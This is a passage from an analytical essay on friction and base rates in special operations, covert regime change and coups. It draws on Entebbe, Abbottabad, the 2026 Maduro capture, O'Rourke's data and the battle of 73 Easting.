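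Damron, a US Air Force major, objects in the thesis *Assault Airlift* (2017) that McRaven's theory concentrates on reaching the objective and neglects getting the force home. McRaven does say that a force must sustain its advantage until the end, but Clipa's figures for the Mussolini rescue suggest that Damron is partly right. The Germans gained relative superiority within four minutes of landing, which was 12% of the mission's schedule. That implies a schedule of about 33 minutes, which must have left out most of the flights in and out.

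Relative superiority is also hard to identify except in hindsight. McRaven calls it necessary for success, but he describes it as the point beyond which success is much more likely than failure. Few missions could succeed without passing such a point, so his claim is nearly true by definition.

Kiras has since proposed a more general theory, in which special operations succeed when leaders balance political control against the units' freedom to adapt. He infers that the theory applies widely because it fits one unusual case, South Africa. A review in *Special Operations Success* (Strategic Studies Quarterly) finds the theory familiar from practice but objects that fitting an outlier doesn't show that it applies widely.

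### Entebbe, Son Tay and Abbottabad

In June 1976 hijackers took an Air France airliner to Entebbe in Uganda, where soldiers of the dictator Idi Amin helped guard the hostages. On the night of 3 July, four Israeli transport planes flew some 2,500 miles and landed unannounced. The first commandos drove towards the terminal in a black Mercedes, hoping the guards would take it for Amin's. Two sentries challenged them anyway. The Israelis opened fire, and the noise gave them away before they reached the building.

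The Israelis ran the rest of the way and shot the hijackers before the hijackers could turn on the hostages. The warning had come too late to help the defenders much. The Israelis had expected to pump fuel from the airport's tanks, which would have kept them on the ground longer, but Kenya let them refuel in Nairobi instead. They saved 102 of the 106 hostages. Three hostages and the assault commander, Yonatan Netanyahu, died during the raid. Ugandans later murdered a fourth hostage, who had been in hospital.

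At Son Tay, a prison camp near Hanoi, American raiders carried out their plan almost perfectly but rescued nobody. On the night of 20 November 1970, one of their helicopters landed its men at the wrong compound, a few hundred metres from the camp, where they met enemy troops. While those men fought their way out, the rest of the force switched to a plan it had rehearsed for losing that group. The raiders were on the ground for 26 minutes and none died, but the cells were empty. The North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners in July, four months before the raid, though the Small Wars Journal review says they did so weeks before it.

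This mission could have been saved by better information but not by better execution. Shortly before the raid, American intelligence chiefs received a report that the camp was empty, but other signs suggested that somebody was there, and they let the raid go ahead. A better reasoner might have weighed the conflicting evidence differently, or might have launched the raid anyway because leaving prisoners behind would have been a serious harm.

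McRaven nevertheless called Son Tay "the best modern example of a successful spec op" because he was judging how well the soldiers performed. If success means freeing prisoners, the raid failed, so even in a list of eight famous raids the number of successes depends on the definition.

The raid on bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011 could have ended the same way. According to Forces News' *Navy SEALs surprise bin Laden's son Khalid*, the CIA was 60% to 80% confident that bin Laden was there. By that estimate, even a faultless raid had a 20% to 40% chance of not finding him.

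One of the two Black Hawk helicopters carrying about two dozen SEALs crash-landed during the raid. It was supposed to hover over the courtyard while the SEALs aboard slid down ropes, but it lost lift because the air was warm and the compound's high walls disturbed the airflow from the rotor. The SEALs had practised on a full-size copy of the compound, but it had wire fences where the real one had solid walls, so the rehearsals didn't reveal the problem.

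The crash injured nobody seriously. The second pilot landed outside the walls instead of hovering over the house, and the SEALs went in on foot, blasting through gates and doors. They killed bin Laden, blew up the damaged helicopter and left after about 40 minutes, ten more than planned. A reserve Chinook carried some of them out. Damron notes that President Barack Obama said a primary consideration in approving the raid was whether the force could get out safely. The planners had placed reserve helicopters inside Pakistan, so the loss of one Black Hawk did not strand anyone.

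### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, after months of preparation, American soldiers seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife, Cilia Flores, at his fortified compound in Caracas. The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reports that a CIA team had been in the country since August, that stealth drones and a source close to Maduro tracked his movements, and that commandos rehearsed on a model of his house.

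General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the official account of the operation at a press conference, transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). The force was ready in early December but waited through Christmas and New Year to have low risk to civilians, a good chance of surprise, tolerable weather and other conditions all at once. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said officials checked the conditions night after night. On the evening of 2 January the weather "broke just enough", in Caine's words, and President Donald Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Washington time.

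More than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases on land and at sea. The helicopters crossed the water at 100 feet while other aircraft disabled Venezuela's air defences. According to the Globe's sources, a cyberoperation also cut power to parts of Caracas. The helicopters reached the compound at 2:01 a.m. local time and were back over the sea, with Maduro aboard, at 4:29.

Trump said the Venezuelans "knew we were coming", while Caine said the force had kept the element of surprise. Both can be right. An American fleet had been gathering offshore since August, so Maduro had good reason to expect an attack, but he didn't know exactly when it would come. Castro was in much the same position before the Bay of Pigs.

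Caine also said that the failure of one component "would have endangered the entire mission", and one nearly did fail. Gunfire hit the leading Chinook as it approached the compound. Capaccio (2026), in *Medal of Honor Pilot Took 4 Armor-Piercing Rounds in Maduro Raid*, reports that 15 rounds struck the helicopter and four struck the legs of its pilot, Eric Slover, who kept control and got the soldiers in. According to Navy Times' *Army helicopter pilot wounded during Maduro raid receives Medal of Honor* (2026), Trump said when awarding him the Medal of Honor that the whole mission had depended on Slover's ability to bear the pain. Such claims are common at medal ceremonies, and a Chinook has a second pilot, but a crash at that moment would at least have turned an arrest into a battle around the wreck.

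The raid wounded seven Americans and killed none, according to Newsday (2026). Cuba announced that 32 of its military and police officers had died. Garcia Cano, Madhani and Janetsky (2026) report that at least 24 Venezuelan security officers were killed, while The Irish Times' *Details emerge of how 'perfectly executed' Maduro raid nearly went wrong* (2026) puts the Venezuelan dead at about 40. Airwars' *U.S. Military Command That Attacked Venezuela Gutted Its Civilian Harm Team* cites reports of up to four civilian deaths.

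In September 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that only a "flawless intelligence picture" had made the capture of Maduro possible. Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, reports that Ellis credited the agency's cyber operators with this picture, which helped the soldiers find and seize him within four minutes of landing. Ellis was praising his own agency, especially a unit that its director had recently promoted, and outsiders can't check what he said. The speed of the capture supports the narrower claim that the Americans knew where in the compound Maduro was, though Slover was still shot despite whatever they knew about its machine guns.

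The raid that captured Maduro had a much smaller aim than the Bay of Pigs invasion. It did not depend on Venezuelans rebelling, and Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. Berg (2026) wrote in *Maduro Captured* on the day of the raid that it was a significant tactical victory, but that it was too early to know whether it would lead to lasting strategic gains.

### A rescue in Iran, 2026

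Three months later, American forces were again on a dirt airstrip in Iran with transport planes that couldn't leave. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. On 3 April, Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter over Isfahan province, and its two crewmen ejected separately. A first force recovered the pilot that day. RTÉ's *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Iranian fire hit two Black Hawks during the search, but both made it out of Iran.

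The second man, a weapons specialist, had sprained his ankle and hidden in a crevice on a hilltop. He made contact and proved his identity, so the rescuers knew they weren't flying into a trap. The CIA spread word inside Iran that the Americans had already found him and were moving him. Other aircraft bombed the roads around his hiding place. Military Times' *The rescue mission that brought 2 F-15E Strike Eagle crew members home* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the second rescue used 155 aircraft, including 64 fighters and 48 tankers but only 13 rescue aircraft. He said the Americans also sent aircraft to seven places to confuse the Iranian searchers.

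Two MC-130 transports flew in some of the roughly 100 commandos, who climbed a 7,000-foot ridge and brought the man down without the Iranians noticing. Then neither transport could take off. The official quoted by Reuters called this a mechanical failure. Military officials quoted in The Irish Times' *‘We got him’* (2026) said that the nose gear of at least one plane, and possibly both, had stuck in the sand. If both planes were stuck, the sand was a common cause of failure, like the dust in 1980, and a third MC-130 would probably not have helped.

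The commanders sent three smaller and lighter turboprop planes instead, which took everyone out in stages while the last men waited for about two hours. The Americans destroyed both transports and four small helicopters before they left. Nearly all of this comes from American officials, who had reason to make the rescue sound daring and well run, though they admitted that the transports were stranded. One of them told Reuters that quick decisions had saved the rescue. Those decisions worked only because suitable aircraft were within reach and could still use the airstrip, which special forces had prepared earlier for emergencies.

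### Compared with the failures

| Operation | Planned or actual exposure | Cover for breakdowns | Rehearsal | Freedom to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Weeks at least | Almost none after the ships fled | Infantry training | Little, as Castro was growing stronger |
| Eagle Claw, 1980 | Two nights and a day | Two spare helicopters of the same type | In parts, never the whole force | Some, but the nights were getting shorter |
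| Son Tay, 1970 | 26 minutes on the ground | Alternative plans for missing groups | More than 100 practice runs | Weeks |
| Entebbe, 1976 | About 90 minutes on the ground | Two places to refuel | Hurried, on a mock-up | Almost none |
| Abbottabad, 2011 | About 40 minutes on the ground | Reserve helicopters nearby | Full-size copy of the compound | Some |
| Caracas, 2026 | About two and a half hours | Many aircraft, and a second wave of strikes | Repeated, on a model of the house | Weeks |
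| Iran, 2026 | About seven hours | Replacement planes of another type | General drills only | Almost none |

The successful and failed operations differ most clearly in how long the forces were exposed. The successful forces went in, did one thing and left in a single night. Eagle Claw's plan had nine stages, and the Bay of Pigs plan had no clear end. The number of stages depends on how finely one divides a plan, but the Abbottabad raid would be shorter than Eagle Claw however the two were divided.

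Being able to wait helped in Caracas, but the Israelis at Entebbe faced the hijackers' deadline, and in 2026 the Iranians were hunting for the hidden airman. Waiting can also do harm, because information becomes outdated. Washington passed up an earlier chance to raid Son Tay in October, though the prisoners had already gone by then.

The cases don't divide neatly by amount of rehearsal either. The Israelis had about a day to practise, while the SEALs had weeks and still failed to anticipate the effect of solid walls. Nobody could have rehearsed the rescue of a particular airman from a particular hilltop, but the same helicopter regiment had practised similar pick-ups. *'Planned and Rehearsed'* (2026) includes a photograph of one in Wyoming in 2023.

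Spare aircraft probably mattered more, and they were easier to provide when secrecy had to last only a few hours. Eagle Claw's planners limited the number of helicopters largely because the operation had to stay secret into a second night. In 2026 the United States was already openly bombing Iran, so it could add aircraft without revealing that a war was under way. It could also use the radio freely once the fighting began. What looks like better planning in the recent cases was partly the freedom to use overwhelming force.

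The seven operations differ in at least five ways, so many explanations fit equally well. The successes prove that an operation can survive friction, sometimes after losing a helicopter, surprise or its way home. They also suggest that serious trouble is common. These five raids were chosen because they succeeded, which should, if anything, favour smooth ones, yet each met a breakdown that could have ended it. Part of the reason may be that people who write about raids prefer dramatic ones.

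## Success rates across many operations

Calculating a success rate requires a list that includes the failures as well as the famous raids. The fullest such list for covert operations is in *Covert Regime Change* (2018) by Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, who set out to record every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. The people the United States backed came to power in 25 of the covert cases (39%) and four of the overt ones.

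### Finding and counting the attempts

The United States suits this kind of count unusually well because its government has declassified many of its Cold War papers, and Congress and the press exposed much else. O'Rourke collected thousands of documents from archives and presidential libraries, and required at least three primary documents for each case. She left out some coups that many people attribute to the CIA, such as those in Greece in 1967 and Argentina in 1976, because she concluded that American officials took no active part, though they may have known the coups were coming.

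She counts an operation as covert regime change if one state tries to replace another's leadership without acknowledging its role. This covers assassination plots, coups, aid to rebels and secret help for a party in an election. It leaves out ordinary spying and secret aid to keep a friendly ruler in power. An attempt succeeds if the side the United States backed takes power, so the Bay of Pigs invasion counts as a failure.

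She counts each campaign against a country as one attempt, even if it contains many operations. For example, the three coups that the CIA encouraged in quick succession against Guatemala's government in 1954 count as one attempt. This makes the success rate higher than it would be for single operations, because a campaign that fails twice and then works counts as one success. Her table lists Chile from 1962 to 1973 as a success, although that campaign included a failed coup attempt in 1970.

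Sixty-four covert attempts are a small sample. If we treat them as independent draws from some underlying success rate, the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance alone could have shifted the result, runs from about 28% to 51%. For the six overt attempts, it runs from about 30% to 90%. These ranges overlap too much to establish that open interventions work better. If secrecy made no difference and chance alone determined which 29 of the 70 attempts succeeded, at least four of the six overt attempts would still succeed about 19% of the time.

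O'Rourke thinks that covert attempts fail more often than overt ones, though she warns against making too much of so small a sample. She gives several plausible reasons. Officials who want to be able to deny an operation give vague orders, which change as intermediaries pass them on. Few people examine the plan. In 1973 and 1974 the 40 Committee, the senior officials who were supposed to evaluate covert actions, approved more than forty of them without once meeting in person. If the press exposes an operation, the sponsor often abandons it. And governments that fear a plot can easily protect themselves by promoting loyalists and setting up rival security services, whereas a weak state can do little to stop an invasion.

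But the overt operations also differed from the covert ones in size. Erica De Bruin notes in a review for the Modern War Institute that the United States sent 21,000 troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 and 8,000 to Grenada in 1983. Those interventions succeeded, as did those in Lebanon in 1958 and Panama in 1989. The two overt failures were against North Korea in 1950 and Libya in 1986. Thousands of troops landing on a small island have advantages whether or not their government acknowledges sending them.

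### Rates by method and by target

The overall figure of 39% conceals very large differences between methods. The intervals in this table use the same calculation as the ones above.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret help in an election | 16 | 12 | 75% | 51% to 90% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 9 | 69% | 42% to 87% |
| Promoting a democratic movement in an authoritarian state | 8 | 4 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
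| Supporting rebels or secessionists | 35 | 4 | 11% | 5% to 26% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 56% |

The attempts add up to more than 64 because some campaigns used several methods, so a success in the table isn't always due to the method beside it. Two of the four successes with rebels, in Guatemala and Nicaragua, also involved coups or elections. Support for rebels brought down a government by itself only in Chad and Afghanistan, where the United States spent more than $6.6 billion during the 1980s.

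The high success rate in elections probably overstates the CIA's influence. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties it paid were already ahead in the polls. The Polish trade union Solidarity had more than nine million members before American money reached it. American money may have mattered more in Chile, where in 1964 the United States gave Eduardo Frei at least $20 million, more than half of what his presidential campaign cost. O'Rourke concludes that covert action worked best where the American contribution could be fairly small, and she accepts that many of the winners might have won without American help.

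The rates also differ sharply by target. Attempts against Soviet allies succeeded 10.3% of the time, against non-aligned states 42.9%, and against America's own allies 69.6%. These percentages fit 3 successes in 29 attempts, 6 in 14 and 16 in 23, for a total of 66 attempts, so O'Rourke seems to have included two plans, for Syria in the 1950s and Grenada in 1979, that the United States aborted before carrying them out. Denison (2020), in *Stay Out of the Regime Change Business*, writes that the vast majority of the successes were against countries already allied with the United States, but that overstates the share, which was 16 of 25 (64%) on these figures.

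Strong governments are harder to overthrow partly because the attempt takes a large organisation, which is hard to keep secret. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of these campaigns, estimated that an anti-Soviet resistance cell of ten people had a 50% chance of containing an informer or agent. If each member carries the same independent risk, that risk is about 6.7%, since 0.933¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. A group of twenty then has a 25% chance of having no informer or agent, and a group of thirty, still too small to overthrow a Soviet-backed government, has about a 12% chance.

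Planners also made avoidable errors. Denison describes the CIA's attempt, begun in 1949, to start a revolt in Albania. Soviet intelligence learned where the agency's Albanian recruits would land, so the authorities were able to capture or kill them. Anti-communist radio programmes aired at 4 p.m., but the government didn't turn on the electricity until 6 p.m. Some of the exiles the CIA backed had worked with the Italian and German occupiers, which gave Albanians little reason to rise up for them.

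O'Rourke tested which features of a target predicted success. Democracies and American allies were easier to overthrow. To her surprise, military and economic strength had no clear effect once she controlled for the other features. She suspects that the election campaigns in France, Italy and Japan, all powerful countries, hid the effect. An effect would also be hard to detect because her fullest model has 13 variables, many of them closely related, and only a few dozen cases.

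None of those variables measures how intricate a plan was, which matters most for the argument about friction. The method of intervention is a rough substitute. A sponsor who funds a party has to pass on money without getting caught, but one who backs rebels has to recruit, train, arm, infiltrate and supply them, and they still have to win. We would expect the gap between 75% and 11% if plans with more steps failed more often, but also if rebels simply faced stronger enemies.

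In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable 13-3*, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) point out that the first 18 attempts against communist rivals all relied on dissidents and all failed. Of the remaining 17 of the 35 attempts, four succeeded (24%), which is still far below the rate for coups. The difficulty of the target therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, though the rebels in those 17 cases may also have been weak in ways that the coup plotters weren't.

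### How far the counting rules move the rate

O'Rourke could reasonably have made some decisions differently. The table shows how changing each one on its own affects the covert rate.

| Counting rule | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Rourke's own | 25 | 64 | 39% |
| The two aborted plans count as failures | 25 | 66 | 38% |
| The 13 campaigns begun in 1949 in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union count as one | 25 | 52 | 48% |
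| Helping a ruling party to stay in power doesn't count | 20 | 59 | 34% |
| No election campaigns count | 13 | 48 | 27% |
| The new government must not later fall to violence | About 12 | 64 | About 20% |

The 13 campaigns in the third row affect the confidence interval as well as the rate. The CIA ran them at the same time, by the same method, against governments that the Soviet Union protected, so Soviet control was a common cause of their failure. They contain less information than 13 independent failures would, so the true uncertainty is wider than 28% to 51%.

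O'Rourke explains the decision behind the fourth row. In five cases (two in Italy and one each in France, Japan and Chile), the United States was helping a governing party win again, which is not regime change in the usual sense. She kept them in partly because they count against her own thesis that covert action tends to fail. That is a good reason to trust her honesty, but an estimate of how often secret plots overthrow governments should probably leave them out. The fifth row, which excludes all elections, is closest to the kind of operation this question is about.

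The last row shows how much the success rate depends on when one judges the outcome. About half of the governments that came to power with covert American help later fell to a coup, revolution, war or assassination, some of them after many years. The Shah of Iran ruled for 25 years after the 1953 coup, so it seems harsh to call that operation a failure, although resentment of it contributed to the 1979 revolution.

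Lebanon can fairly be counted as either a success or a failure. American-backed candidates won the 1957 parliamentary election, and O'Rourke's table marks the covert campaign as a success. But the United States had to send troops the next year to keep the winners in power, and elsewhere in the book she lists Lebanon among the places where the United States intervened openly after failing covertly.

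The original aim may also be unclear. Jenna Jordan, a reviewer in the roundtable, notes that officials who ran the early operations in Eastern Europe may have hoped only to make Soviet rule there more expensive. If so, the campaigns failed at a goal their sponsors weren't seriously pursuing. O'Rourke also checked longer-term results, such as military disputes between the two countries, and found that relations were no better after successful campaigns and worse after failed ones. Jordan replies that this doesn't show whether the new rulers' policies changed, and O'Rourke concedes that her measures are only proxies.

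A covert operation can also fail by not staying secret. In more than 70% of the covert cases, somebody publicly accused the United States of meddling at the time. An accusation isn't proof, and the CIA was blamed for much that it didn't do. But if success meant taking power without a public accusation against the United States, the rate would be much lower than 39%.

### Successes that nobody knows about

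O'Rourke's list may be missing successes that stayed secret. She takes this objection seriously but thinks it is overstated. During the Watergate hearings, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered his officials to report everything they had done that might incriminate the agency. The resulting file, declassified in 2007, covers the 1950s to the 1970s and contains no attempt she had missed. Several people who had planned such operations also told her that her list was complete.

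She suspects that any missing cases are small failures, which would lower the rate further. This is a guess, but it would take many hidden successes to change the rate much. Raising the covert rate to 50% would take 14, with no hidden failures. Raising it to two thirds, the rate for overt operations, would take 53, more than twice the number of known successes. Historians suspect three further attempts that she could not document, in the Philippines, Greece and Iraq. If all three happened and succeeded, the rate would rise only to 42%.

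The larger gap in the record is plans that were considered and dropped. The archives contain many more ideas than operations, and nobody can say how many of the abandoned ideas would have worked. Worldwide data on coups give some idea of how much this gap matters.

### Coups and assassinations

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. In 472 of them the plotters took power, in 408 they tried and failed, and the other 281 were conspiracies that never led to an attempt. The plotters succeeded in 54% of the 880 attempts, or 41% of all events.

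The choice between these base rates depends on what happened to the conspirators. If the police arrested them, they failed to keep a secret, and that failure should count when judging secret plans. If they gave up because the odds looked bad, they showed good judgement. The lower rate may still be too high, because researchers hear of almost every coup that succeeds but only some of the plots that don't. With 880 attempts, chance could shift the 54% by only about three points in either direction, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count.

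Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain another widely used list of coups, which they define as illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. According to O'Rourke, they found that 48% of attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, with peaks around 1970 and 1980 and then a decline until the end of the century. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, use the same data to count 111 successful coups and 112 "coup attempts" in Africa since 1950. The second number must refer to failed attempts, since otherwise almost every coup would have succeeded, so the African success rate is similar, at about 50%. All these numbers are provisional, because in August 2026 Powell and Thyne announced updates that would substantially revise the data.

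The agreement that roughly half of coup attempts succeed is encouraging because researchers define coups so differently. Powell and Thyne (2011) compared earlier lists and found that some counted only coups by the armed forces, others included those by civilians or even mercenaries, and one included revolutions. Standards for success also vary. Some compilers require the new ruler to exercise effective authority for at least a month, so they would count a junta that falls after three weeks as a failure.

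Coup plotters have the advantage of already working inside the state, often with troops under their command, and the decisive part of a coup may take only hours. Nine of the thirteen American-backed coups succeeded, somewhat better than the worldwide average, but the interval around that figure easily includes 50%. Almost all of those against democracies succeeded, compared with only three of the six against authoritarian rulers, who expect coups and take precautions.

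None of the three American assassination efforts in O'Rourke's data killed its target, though assassination looks simpler than invasion. The best known is the series of plots against Castro. Two other leaders, Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, died during coups that the United States supported, but their killers acted without its explicit approval. We can't learn much from three cases, and repeated attempts on one person don't add much. O'Rourke mentions that foreign leaders tried at least twenty times in the 1570s and 1580s to have Elizabeth I of England murdered. She survived every attempt, but the plotters all faced the same queen and many of the same guards.

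### Why plotters with good odds and bad odds both act

A success rate depends partly on which operations people choose to attempt. Suppose two groups of plotters have equal skill, face the same friction and meet the same opportunities to overthrow governments. A quarter of the opportunities offer a 10% chance of success, a quarter 30%, a quarter 50% and a quarter 70%. The cautious group acts only when the chance is at least 50%, and it succeeds in 60% of its attempts. The reckless group acts every time and succeeds in 40%. For every hundred opportunities, the cautious group overthrows 30 governments and the reckless group 40, despite its lower success rate.

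Coup plotters have reason to be cautious, since failure often means prison or death. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups since 1945, uses a statistical model that treats the decision to attempt a coup and its outcome as two linked steps. It finds that the expected chance of success affects whether anybody tries. The observed success rate of about 50% therefore comes from moments that plotters picked as promising, and coups launched at arbitrary times would succeed much less often.

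Officials in Washington were closer to the reckless group, at least when other people bore the risk. Before the Guatemalan coup of 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave odds ranging from less than 20% to "better than 40 percent but less than even". President Eisenhower said afterwards that the 20% figure had persuaded him because it sounded realistic, and that 90% would have made the decision much harder. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, noted after a meeting with President Nixon about Chile, "One in ten chance perhaps". The officer running the coup in Iran asked to continue on the strength of a "slight remaining chance". The coups in Iran and Guatemala worked, so the low estimates weren't always right, but officials didn't treat bad odds as a reason to stop.

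In the roundtable, reviewer Ryan Grauer points out that the United States went on backing dissidents in the 1980s after decades of failure, and doubts that a rational government would have done so. Jordan, another reviewer, asks why anyone would accept even small losses for a plan that will probably fail. In her reply, O'Rourke says that a country as rich as the United States could withstand frequent failures, and that its local allies suffered most of the harm. Covert action also let a president act without committing troops. She adds that small operations tend to grow, and that officials often had poor intelligence and believed exiles who exaggerated their support at home.

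This is a good explanation for some of the attempts. If a success would do twenty times as much good as a failure would do harm, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify trying. De Bruin reports a related argument by the political scientist Michael Poznansky, who thinks that secrecy encourages risky attempts because it shields the sponsor from some of the blame. Grauer's complaint still applies to the early years in Eastern Europe, where the same method failed in country after country, because even long shots should succeed occasionally.

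O'Rourke's 39% is a poor measure of how hard covert action is, because it also depends on how willing sponsors are to attempt operations that will probably fail. A sponsor that became better at planning might take on harder targets and end up with the same rate.

### From a success rate to the chance of each stage

It is tempting to turn a rate for whole operations into a rate for their parts. If a plan has five equal stages and succeeds 39% of the time, each stage must succeed with probability

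*p* = 0.39^(1/5) ≈ 0.83

or 83%, given that the earlier ones have. One could then multiply to estimate the chance of a longer plan. At 83% a stage, a ten-stage plan would work about 15% of the time.

The first weakness is that nobody counted the stages. If each plan had three, the same 39% would imply a success rate of 73% per stage. With ten stages it would imply 91%, and with twenty, 95%. The stages may also differ in difficulty. Four stages at 99% and one at 41% give the same total, and improving the four would barely raise it. The Bay of Pigs, with its hoped-for uprising, looks much more like this uneven case than like five stages of similar difficulty.

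Even if every plan had five stages, the 39% would still be an average over very different operations. Suppose half of them had no chance of success and the other half had a 95% chance at every stage. The second half would succeed 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the overall rate would be 39%, but none of the operations would have an 83% chance at each stage. The 83% figure would also underestimate how often longer plans succeed. At ten stages, the second half would succeed 60% of the time, for an overall rate of 30%, twice the rate predicted by assuming 83% at every stage.

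O'Rourke's results by method and target suggest that her cases are a less extreme mixture of this kind. In such a mixture, adding stages lowers the success rate less than it seems to, and choosing the right target raises it more. Measuring the effect of the stages themselves would require counting the stages in many plans before looking at the outcomes, then comparing long plans with short ones against similar opponents. Neither O'Rourke's data nor the lists of coups allow this comparison.

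### The range that the counts allow

The lowest defensible base rate is about one in ten, which is how often attempts against Soviet allies, and support for rebels generally, succeeded. These operations faced the strongest opposition. Covert campaigns overall succeeded about 39% of the time, or about 27% excluding elections. Coups, which are short and usually carried out by insiders, succeeded in about half of recorded attempts, or about two fifths of cases if known conspiracies are included.

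A reasonable starting estimate of the success rate for an intricate, secret and hostile operation by outsiders is 25%, though 10% or 50% would also be consistent with these data. The choice among these figures would depend mostly on how strong the opponent was and how promising the moment looked to whoever decided to act.

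## Wars in which one side saw far more than the other

If friction comes mainly from poor information, an army that sees much more than its enemy should suffer much less friction. Admiral William Owens, the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces in the mid-1990s, expected this. In his introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), a collection edited by Stuart Johnson and Martin Libicki, he described a "system of systems" that would combine sensors covering a wide area in all weather, computers and communications that turn the sensor data into orders, and precise weapons. The early goal, according to Watts, was to track most or all of the militarily important objects in a cube about 200 nautical miles on a side.

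In 1995 Owens conceded that war is chaotic and that no system would work flawlessly. He promised only to reduce American fog and friction enough to give "a radically better edge" over opponents who lacked such a system. He later made a bolder claim. His book was called *Lifting the Fog of War* (reviewed in Schrage 2001, *War's Coming Digital Fog*), and Watts quotes him as saying that the new technology challenged "all the hoary dictums about the fog and friction of war".

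The bold claim implies that a well-informed army will meet little friction, while the modest one implies only that it will usually win, which it could do despite a lot of friction.

### Pilots who never saw their attacker

Air combat provides some of the best data. Watts counts more than 280 engagements between American and North Vietnamese aircraft from 1965 to January 1973 in which at least one side lost an aircraft. The Americans shot down about 190 aircraft and lost 92. Analysts reconstructed 112 of these engagements, all from the last 13 months, and found that 81% of the crews who lost their aircraft, across both sides, noticed the attack too late to respond or not at all.

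That figure leaves out the crews who survived, so it can't show how much awareness mattered. Later trials came closer to measuring it. In the late 1970s, American pilots flew hundreds of mock battles over Nevada while testers varied the number of aircraft and how much help each side got from ground radar controllers. One of the analysts judged that human interactions had affected the results five times as much as those variables. In a larger test in flight simulators in the early 1980s, one side had a new medium-range radar missile. The testers expected the missile to decide the fights, but found that the most important factor was how well each crew understood where everyone was and what they were about to do.

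The clearest comparison involved a data link called JTIDS, which showed each pilot the friendly and hostile aircraft around him and which targets his companions had chosen. F-15 fighters with the link flew against F-15s without it, and both sides had the same kind of radar plane in support. The side with the link destroyed at least four aircraft for each one it lost. Watts doesn't report how many fights this covers, but because the two sides had similar aircraft, better information probably explains most of the gap. He adds that the advantage would last only until the other side had a similar link.

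These trials support the modest claim and also show that friction persists among crews with excellent equipment. Billy Sparks, a veteran pilot who helped run or analyse several of the tests, said he had never seen pilots divide their targets perfectly in a fight of four against four or larger. In one practice fight, four pilots failed to target two of their four opponents at the start, and all eight aircraft were "dead" within one minute and 52 seconds.

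### What the winners of the Gulf War struggled with

In 1991 the American-led coalition had satellites, airborne radar and almost complete control of the air over Iraq and Kuwait, but it still met considerable friction. On the second and third nights of the war, low cloud over Baghdad stopped or spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. Some F-111 crews turned back because they could not find their refueling tankers. Pilots flew higher to avoid Iraqi guns, which made their unguided bombs much less accurate.

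The coalition's worst intelligence failure concerned Iraq's nuclear programme, which it had set out to destroy. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by switching from plutonium to enriched uranium, which it pursued by three methods at once, and by hiding the work behind decoy buildings and front companies. By the last days of the war, the coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites, so crews could not aim their accurate laser-guided bombs at the rest.

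Iraq's troubles were far worse. It lost 33 aircraft in air combat and probably shot down one. Coalition crews flew more than 68,000 armed sorties, while Iraqi crews flew fewer than 1,000. When at least two Iraqi brigades tried to move south at night, an airborne radar detected them, and aircraft stopped them before they reached the Saudi border. Watts's impression is that the coalition had about as much friction as the Germans did in France in 1940, though he admits he can't measure this precisely. If he is right, half a century of better sensors had not reduced the winner's friction much, but *relative friction* still strongly favoured the winner.

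In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition also had more aircraft, better weapons and better-trained soldiers, so its victory alone doesn't show how much information contributed. Biddle (1996) tried to separate these causes in *Victory Misunderstood*, asking why the coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 Six-Day War. Air attack doesn't fully explain the low losses, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived it and many of their crews fought back.

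### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's main evidence comes from a single battle, 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, an American armoured cavalry regiment advancing through a sandstorm ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard. The Americans' thermal sights let them see tanks through the sand from more than 1,600 metres further away than the Iraqis could. One troop, under Captain H. R. McMaster, had nine tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles, and hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In all, the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire and apparently another to their own.

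The Iraqis had made two mistakes that magnified the American advantage. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. Shells went through the piles, which were also the only things that stood out on the flat desert. Their outposts also gave no warning, so many crews were not in their vehicles when the attack began. After weeks of bombing, some mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran to their shelters.

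The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, and the US Army reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation, then reran it under different conditions. About 70 American vehicles took part.

| American side | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor | None | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor | Adequate | About 2 |
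| As in the real battle | Good | None | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Good | Adequate | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor | None | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor | Adequate | 39 |
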